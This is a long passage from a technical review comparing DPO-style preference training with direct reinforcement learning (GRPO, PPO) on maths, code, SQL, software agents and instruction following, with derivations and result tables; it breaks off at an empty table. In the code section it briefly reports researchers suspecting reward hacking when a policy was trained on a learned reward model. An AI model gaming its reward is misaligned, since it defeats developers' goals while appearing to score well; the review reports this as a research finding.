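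This argument assumes equal numbers of answers, but the experiment gave each problem 20 answers in one version and 160 in the other. If a problem's pass rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 18% with 20 answers and 80% with 160. A single correct answer also gets a smaller advantage in a small group, +1 in a group of two compared with +3.87 in a group of sixteen.

The largest gap in the results fits this concern. On the 2025 AIME, a hard competition, the DeepSeek model trained with two answers solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, while the one trained with sixteen solved 56.4%. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 4.6 points higher with two answers than with sixteen. Wu and colleagues accept that discarding so many answers could keep a policy from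 reaching its best performance, and they suggest adapting the group size during training.

*Search-E1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Reducing the group size from five answers to three lowered the score by 0.9 points. The paper attributes the drop to groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, although those groups also provided no training examples for a second stage.

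*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that small groups give too little weight to rare successes. It took 50 problems from each of two mathematics collections, all of which a 4-billion-parameter model had got right exactly once in eight answers, and estimated each problem's true pass rate from 128 answers. The true rate appeared to be below one in eight for 24 problems in one collection and 15 in the other. The group of eight did give the success too small an advantage in those cases, but they were a minority in both collections.

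### Where each loss would end

The KL-penalised objective has a definite optimum, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), so with pass/fail rewards every correct answer gains by the same factor. If the reference model's pass rate is p, the best policy's is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With p = 0.25 and a KL weight of β = 1, this gives 0.68/1.43, or about 47.5%. Going higher would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum rises to 99.99%.

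GRPO settles at a higher pass rate than this formula gives, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the reward but not the penalty. Mroueh analyzes the case where each round finds the best policy for advantages computed from the previous round's pass rate. The pass rate then approaches a fixed point that is always above the reference model's pass rate. For the same starting rate and KL weight, Mroueh's formula gives about 0.81 instead of 0.475.

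DPO has no such stopping point when the labels are certain, because raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's always reduces the loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that β then no longer constrains the final policy. If there are only two possible answers and one always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 1, however large β is. β still affects how fast the policy gets there.

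With human preferences, this can cause overfitting. People might prefer an answer 80% of the time, but if the data contain only a few judgements and they all agree, DPO treats the preference as certain. A reliable verifier's labels are certain, so it is fine for the wrong answer's probability to go to zero. The harm comes from losing the anchor to the reference model, because that anchor also preserves everything the verifier doesn't check.

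Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss called IPO, which replaces the logistic function with a squared error around a finite target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The coefficient τ has the same role in IPO as β has in DPO. In the two-answer example, with a reference model that gives each answer a probability of 50%, IPO's optimum gives the winner 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Both methods were also tested on toy problems without a language model, using small policies over three possible answers and one training example of each pairing. DPO pushed the answer that won both its comparisons towards a probability of 1 at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

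When answers are marked pass or fail, the gap between the log-ratios of a correct and a wrong answer is 1/β at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. IPO has the same target when τ = β/2. REBEL, which fits reward differences with a squared loss, also has this target. Preference pairs with pass/fail labels can therefore lead to the same optimum as direct RL if the loss has a finite target.

The difference in end points may matter less in practice than in theory. Developers stop DPO long before the gap becomes infinite, and many direct RL runs set the KL weight to zero. Wu and colleagues' GRPO objective has no KL term. Without that term, direct RL doesn't favor policies close to the starting model either, because every policy that always answers correctly earns the same maximum reward, however far it has moved.

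### When correct answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose training halves the correct answer's probability and cuts the wrong answer's to an eighth. The gap is log 4, the same as if the correct answer's probability had doubled and the wrong answer's had halved, so the loss is the same. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

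The loss permits this outcome, but the update rule contains +v<sub>c</sub>, which by itself makes the chosen answer more likely. The trouble comes from the other term. The two answers share the model's parameters, so pushing the rejected answer down also moves the chosen one. For a small step, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to

$$v_c\cdot v_c-v_c\cdot v_r$$

If the two score vectors are unrelated, the second product is near zero and the chosen answer becomes more likely. If they point in similar directions and the rejected answer's vector is longer, the second product can exceed the first, and the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves a version of this using the model's internal representations of the two answers. The more similar these representations are, the more the chosen answer's probability tends to fall. Correct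 and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem often share most of their steps, so this is likely to affect them.

Experiments on general preference data show that DPO can raise the probability of chosen answers, as intended, but can also lower it. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and others similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected answer, and barely affected unrelated answers. The paper suggests that such spillovers between examples may lower the probability of chosen answers when a model trains on a larger dataset. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), DPO reduced the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers across a whole test set.

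Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers. If it goes to other correct solutions, the pass rate need not fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* warns that when few answers are correct, almost any such shift is harmful.

Sampling answers from the current policy gives some protection, because v̄<sub>c</sub> − v̄<sub>w</sub> is then on average a positive multiple of ∇p. A small enough step along that average raises the problem's pass rate, even if a particular correct answer becomes less likely. This holds for both GRPO and DPO's first update. It fails for answers from an older model or a person, because their score vectors no longer average to zero under the current policy. An offline trainer also never samples the answers that gained probability, so the verifier can't reject the wrong ones.

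The usual remedy, which Pang and colleagues needed for their word problems, is to add the chosen answer's negative log-probability to the loss. If w is DPO's current weight, βσ(−u), and λ is the weight of the added term, the update becomes

$$(w+\lambda)\,v_c-w\,v_r$$

The chosen answer now loses probability only if v<sub>c</sub>·v<sub>r</sub> exceeds (1 + λ/w) times v<sub>c</sub>·v<sub>c</sub>. If λ equals w, the overlap must be twice as large as before. As the policy separates the pair, w shrinks while λ stays the same, so the chosen answer is better protected. But the update also gradually becomes plain imitation of the chosen answer, and it continues even after the policy has learned to prefer that answer.

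## Do preference pairs match direct RL in mathematics?

Preference pairs seem to match direct RL when the answers are sampled during training. In the closest comparison, online DPO and GRPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to almost the same accuracy, while DPO on answers sampled once beforehand did clearly worse. Some other experiments favor preference pairs and others favor direct RL, but each changed something besides the loss, such as when the answers were sampled, the training code or the length limit.

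### Early results with pairs

On grade-school problems, Pang and colleagues compared their training on pairs with imitation and plain DPO, not with direct RL. Imitating human-written solutions brought their Llama 2 model to 63.5% accuracy, and imitating its own correct solutions brought it to 65.2%. One round of training on pairs brought it to 73.1%. Plain DPO on the same pairs, without the added term that protects correct answers, reached 61.8%.

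Three more rounds raised the score to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds of the original size. The second round probably helped more because it used fresh answers, although each new round also replaced the reference model with the latest policy. On harder competition problems, the whole procedure raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%.

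### One model at several levels of freshness

Lanchantin and colleagues made the missing comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and testing it on held-out NuminaMath problems and two other sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard errors in brackets. As before, s is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers.

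| Training method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

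Online DPO scores less than a point above GRPO on two tests and less than a point below it on the third. The standard errors come from 50 sampled answers per problem, not from repeated training runs, so a second run of each method could easily reverse the order. The gap between offline and online DPO is five points on MATH-500 and is in the same direction on every test.

Refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough to close that gap. But unlike the offline run, the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model, which may account for some of the five points.

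GRPO's score on MATH-500 varied with the number of answers per problem, from 55.7% with four to 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. If the comparison had included only the four-answer version, DPO would have appeared to win by three points.

Replacing DPO, which uses only two answers from each group, with GroupDPO, which uses every correct–wrong pair, made no substantial difference to accuracy on validation problems. Adding a small amount of the GRPO loss to GroupDPO didn't help either. Both results fit the earlier calculation that the two losses initially push the policy in the same direction.

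The extra term that Pang and colleagues needed also didn't help here. Lanchantin and colleagues say this is because the probability of correct answers didn't fall much in their runs. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 updates between refreshes, compared with 100 or fewer here, so fresher answers may have made the extra term unnecessary.

### How training can collapse

Online DPO was sometimes unstable. At the start of training, the policy's shorter answers were more likely to be correct than its longer ones. With a fixed reference model or faster training, the policy could start writing extremely short answers, and its validation accuracy dropped. Updating the reference model reduced this risk, and in stable runs the answers gradually grew longer.

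The policy's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, also fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO. This matters because a policy that keeps writing the same solution produces fewer groups with both right and wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no fall in the offline run, but they measured entropy on the training answers, which the current policy hadn't written, so they could have missed one. Rewarding the policy for staying uncertain didn't reliably solve the problem.

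DPO runs also diverged suddenly, though less often with a larger epsilon, a constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, plus epsilon. When the gradients are close to zero and epsilon is tiny, noise alone can produce a full-sized step. The mathematics runs used an epsilon of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ in the chat runs. GRPO also had a stability problem when the loss divided each answer's contribution by its length.

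### Experiments that favour direct RL

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO was clearly ahead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tuned the settings of their methods. Their iterative DPO samples new answers only between rounds. RAFT imitates the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, and RAFT++ also corrects for answers that the model wrote several updates ago.

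| Training method | Answers in the loss | MATH-500 | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 41.3% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | correct–wrong pairs | 76.0% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | correct only | 77.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | correct and wrong | 79.0% | 52.5% |
| REINFORCE | correct and wrong | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 80.2% | 56.1% |
| GRPO | correct and wrong | 81.3% | 56.3% |

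Iterative DPO finished 7.5 points behind GRPO on average, but it used different training code and older answers. The information lost in making pairs is a poor explanation for the gap, because RAFT trains only on correct answers and still beat DPO.

In the same experiments, GRPO beat REINFORCE mainly because it ignores groups in which every answer is wrong. With a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, REINFORCE lowers the probability of every answer in such a group, and this harmed the policy. DPO also ignores these groups, so it shares the main benefit that Xiong and colleagues found in GRPO.

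Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), a team with some of the same members, had run a similar comparison with PPO. They started from the same Qwen model and scored answers by rule. For iterative DPO, they paired the highest-scoring answer in each group with the lowest-scoring one. PPO averaged 51.8% over five tests, and iterative DPO averaged 47.0%. The trained models were released as RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*.

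Most of that 4.8-point gap comes from one test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. PPO solved 13 of them (43.3%) and DPO solved 8 (26.7%). On the other four tests, PPO's average lead was 1.9 points. Xiong and colleagues later left AIME out of their tests because its results were so noisy.

PPO also outperformed DPO in a second comparison, which used a smaller training set of MATH problems. PPO averaged 50.5% to DPO's 44.1% and led on all five tests, so a few problems are less likely to explain this result. As in the later experiment, though, PPO and DPO also differed in how often the trainer refreshed the answers.

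DPO matched PPO's average of 51.8% when it started from a model already trained to imitate solutions. That training had itself raised the model to 44.4%, and PPO started without it, so the tie doesn't show that the two methods are equal. Adding Pang and colleagues' extra term to DPO lowered the average from 47.0% to 46.2%, as RLHFlow also reported.

A more recent paper, *G3PO* (2026), found no consistent winner between GRPO with a verifier and GOPO, a preference-based method. GRPO did slightly better on school-level problems, and the two were closer on competition problems. GOPO got its signal from a process reward model, which scores the reasoning and not just the final result, so the two methods differed in the source of their signal as well as its form.

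### A short warm-up and one batch of pairs

The strongest result for pairs comes from Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?* They run GRPO briefly, freeze the resulting policy, and sample eight answers from it to each of 1,500 training problems. They form one pair for every problem with both a correct and a wrong answer, then train the original model on these pairs with DPO. Because this training doesn't start from the warmed-up policy's weights, the warm-up can help only through the sampled answers.

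| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | GPU-hours | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1% | – | 45.8% | – |
| DPO, no warm-up | 56.2% | 2.2 | 47.1% | 2.6 |
| DPO after 150 GRPO steps | 62.4% | 3.8 | 46.4% | 4.5 |
| DPO after 500 GRPO steps | 58.5% | 10.4 | 49.4% | 11.4 |
| DPO after 1,000 GRPO steps | 57.6% | 20.8 | 47.9% | 21.8 |
| GRPO, two answers per problem | 51.6% | 26.6 | 46.1% | 27.2 |
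| GRPO, four answers per problem | 53.2% | 52.2 | 47.5% | 54.2 |

On the Qwen model, the best version beat two-answer GRPO by 10.8 points in about a seventh of the time. Ordinary offline DPO, without any warm-up, beat GRPO by 4.6 points, nearly half of that lead. Lanchantin and colleagues had found instead that GRPO beat offline DPO.

The GRPO baseline looks weak. GRPO improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 10.7 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, but by only 0.3 or 1.7 points in this one. The training problems and test settings differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. With Qwen, 1,000 steps of GRPO raised the pass rate on the training problems only from 40.3% to 44.6%.

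Verma and Ravindran suspect that the length limit hurt GRPO. Its outputs had to fit in 384 tokens, which cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, and the verifier marked sound but unfinished reasoning as wrong. The researchers allowed 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama when collecting preference pairs, so DPO received cleaner labels. They acknowledge that they chose settings to save compute and that a better-tuned GRPO might narrow the gap.

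The small groups are probably not the main cause, since doubling them added only 1.4 to 1.6 points, and two-answer GRPO did well in the experiments described earlier. But those runs averaged each update over 512 answers. Judging by the batch settings, each update here used a few dozen at most, which would make it much noisier. Verma and Ravindran also trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the model's own weights unchanged, but the same restriction applied to DPO.

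The starting score is also puzzling. In other measurements, the untrained Qwen model scores around 76% on MATH-500, higher than every trained score in the table. A tight length limit could explain the low scores in the table. It could also explain some of DPO's gain, because some rejected answers broke off before giving a result, so the pairs may have taught the model to finish in time as well as to reason better.

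Verma and Ravindran attribute the success of the short warm-up to more informative pairs. They argue that a little GRPO makes the policy uncertain about more problems, while a lot makes it overconfident. They measure this by the share of usable problems with three to five correct answers out of eight, and by the average entropy of the pass/fail results. The number of pairs can't explain the success, since it stayed between 680 and 708 throughout.

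Their evidence for this explanation is thin. The two measures' reported correlations with final accuracy are 0.37 and 0.25, across only six warm-up lengths. With six points, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Both correlations also become negative when recalculated from the published figures without the 150-step run.

The claimed saving in compute also needs some caution. DPO after 1,000 steps of warm-up took 20.8 GPU-hours, including the warm-up, yet 1,000 steps of two-answer GRPO alone supposedly took 26.6. If the warm-up figure is right, the full GRPO run should have taken at most about 18.6 hours, and the 150-step version reduced compute by a factor of about five. The paper's abstract gives a factor of about four.

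The comparison between the DPO runs on Qwen still holds, because they shared a loss, a starting model and almost the same number of pairs. Using answers from a policy briefly trained for 150 steps, instead of answers from the original model, improved the result by 6.2 points. On Llama, 150 steps brought no benefit, and 500 steps brought a gain of 2.3 points. About 30% of Llama's early answers had no final result that the verifier could read, and Verma and Ravindran think the longer warm-up helped by teaching the model the required format.

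They also tried IPO, the loss with a finite target, on the pairs collected after 300 steps. It scored 53.2%, six points below DPO, so the finite target was no advantage here.

Choosing suitable problems affected the supply of pairs more than the warm-up did. Replacing the hardest level of training problems with an easier one raised the share of usable problems from 26% to 47%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes the answers more random, had a similar effect.

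### Why old answers hurt

A fixed set of pairs can teach the policy only about the answers it contains. Suppose a problem has just three possible answers, and the only training pair prefers the correct one to one of the wrong ones. Two very different policies can then have the same DPO loss:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer in the pair | Wrong answer outside the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 60% | 10% |
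| Policy A | 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.5% | 89.5% |

Both policies make the correct answer 20 times as likely as the wrong answer in the pair, and the loss depends only on this ratio. Yet policy A has a pass rate of 90%, while policy B's is 10%. If the trainer drew eight new answers from policy B, there would be a 57% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and the sample would almost certainly also include the wrong answer that the pair left out. The next pair would then correct the mistake. If the trainer keeps using old answers, the mistake can persist throughout training.

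Theorists call this a problem of coverage, which is how well the training answers represent those that a policy might write. According to Verma and Ravindran, Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline DPO needs global coverage to succeed, while methods that keep sampling from the policy need only partial coverage. Roughly, global coverage includes the answers of any policy that training might reach, while partial coverage includes only those of policies near the reference model. In the three-answer example, a larger sample would soon have included the missing answer, but no sample could include every wrong solution that a language model might write to a competition problem.

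Coverage may also explain why a brief warm-up helped. The warmed-up policy writes answers closer to the final policy's, so its pairs correct more relevant mistakes. But by that reasoning a long warm-up should work better than a short one, and it didn't in the Qwen results.

Fresh answers may not remove every difference between the methods. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can be exactly right and the policy is flexible enough to represent the best solution, the two methods do equally well. If the policy isn't flexible enough, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, even when DPO uses fresh answers. DPO is sure to do better only if the policy is flexible enough and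 the reward model can't be exactly right.

A reliable verifier is like a perfectly accurate reward model, so this analysis gives no reason to expect preference pairs to win when answers can be checked. Shi and colleagues illustrated the effect by freezing half the layers of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, after which reinforcement learning beat online DPO. Verma and Ravindran's adapters also restrict what the policy can represent, yet DPO won in their experiments, another sign that their GRPO runs fell far short of what the method can achieve. The theory doesn't fit verifiers exactly, because it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that judges are sometimes inconsistent.

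Shi and colleagues find that DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while DPO's policy has to learn, for every token, how likely the reference model is to finish well from there. In a simple two-token task with d features, of which only k affect the reward, the error in recovering the reward shrinks in proportion to d/n for DPO and k log(d)/n for the best reward model, where n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 features and 10 that matter, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

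This advantage doesn't carry over directly to RL with a verifier. Direct RL doesn't need to learn a reward, but its policy still has to learn which tokens lead to correct answers. The result is more relevant to training a reward model on verifier-labelled pairs.

### Reusing answers and saving compute

DPO tolerates older answers, which is useful because generating answers takes a lot of compute. If the generating model stays fixed for 100 updates, many machines can generate the answers for all those updates in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues tested older answers only with DPO. They restricted GRPO to answers from the current policy because the proof that justifies PPO's reuse of older answers doesn't cover the way GRPO computes advantages. Their table therefore doesn't show how GRPO would perform with answers up to 100 updates old.

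Direct RL can also reuse answers, usually through importance sampling, which relies on the same kind of probability ratio as the standard GRPO objective. Over a whole answer, this ratio can become extreme. If each of 100 tokens has become 5% more likely, the whole answer has become about 130 times as likely. Practical methods therefore apply the ratio token by token and clip it.

Xiong and colleagues tested the ratio and clipping on RAFT, which made several updates on each batch of answers. Adding both raised its average from 52.3% to 56.1% on the Qwen model and from 25.9% to 27.6% on a smaller Llama model. Adding the ratio without clipping did worse than adding neither. Like DPO, losses that fit a target computed from the reward, such as REBEL and QRPO, do not use the ratio.

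DPO also uses less memory than GRPO, because each training step processes two answers per problem instead of the whole group. The saving applies only to training, because the trainer still has to sample enough answers to find one right and one wrong. Direct RL can make a similar saving by using smaller groups, as the earlier comparison of two-answer and sixteen-answer GRPO showed.

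## Which route does better in code and instruction following?

Direct RL scored higher in most published comparisons on code and on instructions that a program can check, sometimes by a wide margin. But in nearly all of them, direct RL trained on the policy's own recent answers, while the preference pairs came from a stored dataset, an older policy or other models. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO on mathematics, but none of these comparisons did the same for code or instruction following.

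### Competition programming

An early comparison comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Code Llama models of three sizes on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests showed which ones were correct. When the model had no correct program for a problem, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in five attempts:

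| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Starting model | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Starting model | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
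| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

DPO lowered every score. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

The gap was even wider on CodeContests, a harder set of problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, used the public tests to pick ten, and submitted those. The 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised that to 22.4%. After DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments of code. With an iterative version of DPO, it solved 3.2%.

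PPO's lead depended on careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and the team's initial settings, PPO cut the largest model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Tuning DPO in a similar way might have narrowed the gap.

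The source of the chosen answers may also have hurt DPO. The largest starting model solved 3.9% of the competition-level test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were equally hard for it, about 96% of the pairs at that level paired a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed attempts. The two programs in such a pair differ in who wrote them as well as in correctness, so the loss can fall as the policy moves away from its usual way of writing code, even if its programs don't get better.

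Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. They trained code models on programs labelled by tests, most of which the models had written themselves. For two Qwen models, they added reference solutions that a larger Qwen model had rewritten. They left these out for a DeepSeek model because adding them made the results worse.

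DPO improved scores only slightly in experiments by Nechnech and colleagues. The smallest Qwen model rose from 68.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and from 24.0% to 24.5% on the harder BigCodeBench. They attribute the small gains to coarse labels, since a program with one faulty function is marked entirely wrong. Training with a separate label for each function did better on the harder tests. But an all-or-nothing reward in direct RL is just as coarse, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either route.

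### Program speed

Speed is a graded reward, so converting it to preference pairs loses information. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation, DPO and GRPO at making programs more efficient, starting each from Qwen 2.5 3B. The model receives a problem, an existing program and that program's measured performance, and has to write a better program. At test time it repeats this for several rounds, keeping a new program only if it beats the previous one.

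They tested the models on 300 problems and ranked each program against stored human solutions, of which the dataset had about 107 per problem. These are the results after four rounds:

| Training | Programs that passed all tests | Human solutions beaten on time | Human solutions beaten on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.3% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 40.8% | 40.7% |

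If a failed program counts as beating no human solutions, GRPO's working programs were faster than about 72% of human solutions, compared with 55% for DPO's. GRPO therefore seems to have produced faster programs, not just more working ones. It also made both very fast and very slow programs more common. After eight rounds, 8.0% of its programs were faster than every human solution and 7.3% were slower than all of them. Both figures were below 1% for the untrained model.

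The DPO and GRPO runs differed in much more than the loss. To build each DPO example, Du and colleagues randomly drew three stored solutions that the policy had not written. They put the one of middle efficiency in the prompt and marked the most efficient as chosen and the least efficient as rejected. GRPO executed the policy's own attempts and rewarded format and correctness as well as efficiency. Before GRPO, the model had also trained on about 2,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro responses that included reasoning before the code. The team credits GRPO's success to the model learning from its own executed programs, which is plausible, but a model that reasons first might write faster programs under either loss.

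A graded reward may matter less when the goal is only correctness. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with the share of tests passed. The graded reward sped up early learning. By the end, the model trained with it did slightly better on single attempts but worse when given many attempts. The sets of training problems the two models could solve differed by only 97. If direct RL benefits so little from the extra detail, losing it in a conversion to pairs probably does little harm.

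### A reward model between the tests and the policy

Zeng and colleagues kept freshness the same in both arms of their experiment. In each, the policy wrote eight new programs per question and learned by the same RL algorithm, a variant of REINFORCE. One arm used their reward model's scores, and the other used the tests directly. The table averages nine scores from four families of coding tests:

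| Starting model | Before training | Reward model trained on pairs | Tests directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The first two models show differences of 0.6 points in opposite directions, which could easily be noise. The third, which had no instruction training, did clearly better with the tests than with the reward model. It ended below its starting score on four of the nine measures with the reward model, but on only one with the tests. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Another possible cause is that the reward model was trained only on programs from the instruction-trained coding model, so the base model's programs may have been unlike its training data. However, it wasn't trained on the general-purpose model's programs either, and it worked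 well for that model.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing information in pairs. The pairs used the share of tests passed, while the direct reward was all-or-nothing, so in that respect the reward model had the finer signal. But it had less data, since only 46,618 of the 87,149 questions yielded a usable pair. It also required more computation, because training it took 24 hours on eight A100 processors before an RL run of about six hours on eight H100s.

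### Database queries

A program can easily check a database query by running it and comparing the result with that of a reference query. *ExCoT* (2025) trained a model with DPO on pairs of GPT-4o's queries, which raised its accuracy. It then sampled queries from the updated model, ran them, formed new pairs and trained again, for three or more rounds. Accuracy kept rising, so fresh answers seem to help DPO here as they did in mathematics.

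Pairs can also work when the policy wrote neither answer. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) paired reference queries with queries by a 32-billion-parameter model and used them to train a smaller model from the same family. Accuracy on the standard Spider test rose from 51.0% to 69.0%. SimPO, a DPO variant, reached 68.7% on the same pairs. The design resembles the one that harmed Code Llama, so chosen answers from a dataset don't always harm the model. Without a direct RL run to compare against, though, we can't tell whether 69.0% is good for this model and data.

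Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KwaiSQL*, used both methods in sequence. They first trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, rewarding queries that returned the right result. Progress stopped after about 30 steps, when accuracy on BIRD, a harder test, had risen from 70.1% to 73.3%. They then used DPO to train the model to pick the better of two queries, given summaries of their results. The queries were part of the prompt, and the chosen and rejected answers were only the labels A and B.

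Learning to choose also slightly improved the model's own queries. GRPO had raised the share of questions with at least one correct query in 16 attempts from 80.8% to 81.8%, and DPO raised it further to 82.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the parameters the two tasks share. A training step that makes the right label more likely also makes correct queries more likely if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions.

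The last gain is about 16 questions on BIRD's development set, so it needs a repeat run before anyone relies on it. The finished system reached 74.7%, but it wrote 16 queries for each question and picked one, while the GRPO model reached 73.3% with a single query. Neither figure shows that DPO would have beaten GRPO from the same starting point. The result suggests that pairs can teach the model something different from what the reward teaches, because the model sees both queries side by side.

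### Software agents

A software agent reads a project's code, edits it and runs commands until it submits a change, so each training answer is slow and expensive to produce. SWE-bench Verified, a common test, has 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem normally needs its own working copy of the project. *SWE-World* (2026) tries to avoid this by training models to predict what a command or a test would return.

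*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses offline preference training instead of online RL because of cost. The agent can interact with its environment up to 200 times per problem. Tests then check the final code, and a run that passes is preferred to one that fails.

The paper's loss adds an entropy bonus so that the agent keeps trying different approaches. Under the ordinary KL-penalised objective, two correct solutions keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. If one was ten times as likely as the other under the reference model, the paper's settings would reduce that ratio to about eight to one. Variety is useful because the full system runs the agent 16 times on each problem and submits the most promising result.

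Qwen3-Coder-30B initially solved 37.7% of problems in a single run, rising to 43.8% after imitation and 49.8% after training on pairs. A version based on KTO reached 51.6% and needs less memory, because the trainer doesn't have to process two long runs together.

Yu and colleagues compare their full system with DeepSWE, an agent trained by online RL. The comparison shows, at most, that offline training with little compute can produce a competitive agent. Their system solved 60.4% and DeepSWE 58.8%, which they take as a sign that offline preference training can be more effective. That conclusion is too strong because the 60.4% is the best of three runs, which averaged 59.4%, and because the agents started from different models, one of them already specialised in code. Their tools and computing budgets may also have differed.

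*OffSeeker* (2026) made the same choice for agents that carry out long research tasks. It sampled several runs per task from a model already trained by imitation, then paired each of the two best runs with each of the two worst. This gave about 21,000 pairs, and training required no new runs.

Developers who can't run online RL can still collect answers in advance and train on their rewards directly, without forming preference pairs. *SPOGW* (2025) did this with GRPO to train a model that designs workflows, which are programs that chain several steps together. Scoring a workflow requires running code and calling outside services that sometimes fail, and a failure during online training could stop the run. The method therefore collects a batch of workflows with their rewards, updates the policy on them, and repeats.

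### Instructions that a program can check

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on the same prompts with the same checkers. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with up to five constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that had to appear several times. Training started from two 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, one trained by imitation and the other by imitation followed by DPO on general preferences.

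| Starting model | New training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
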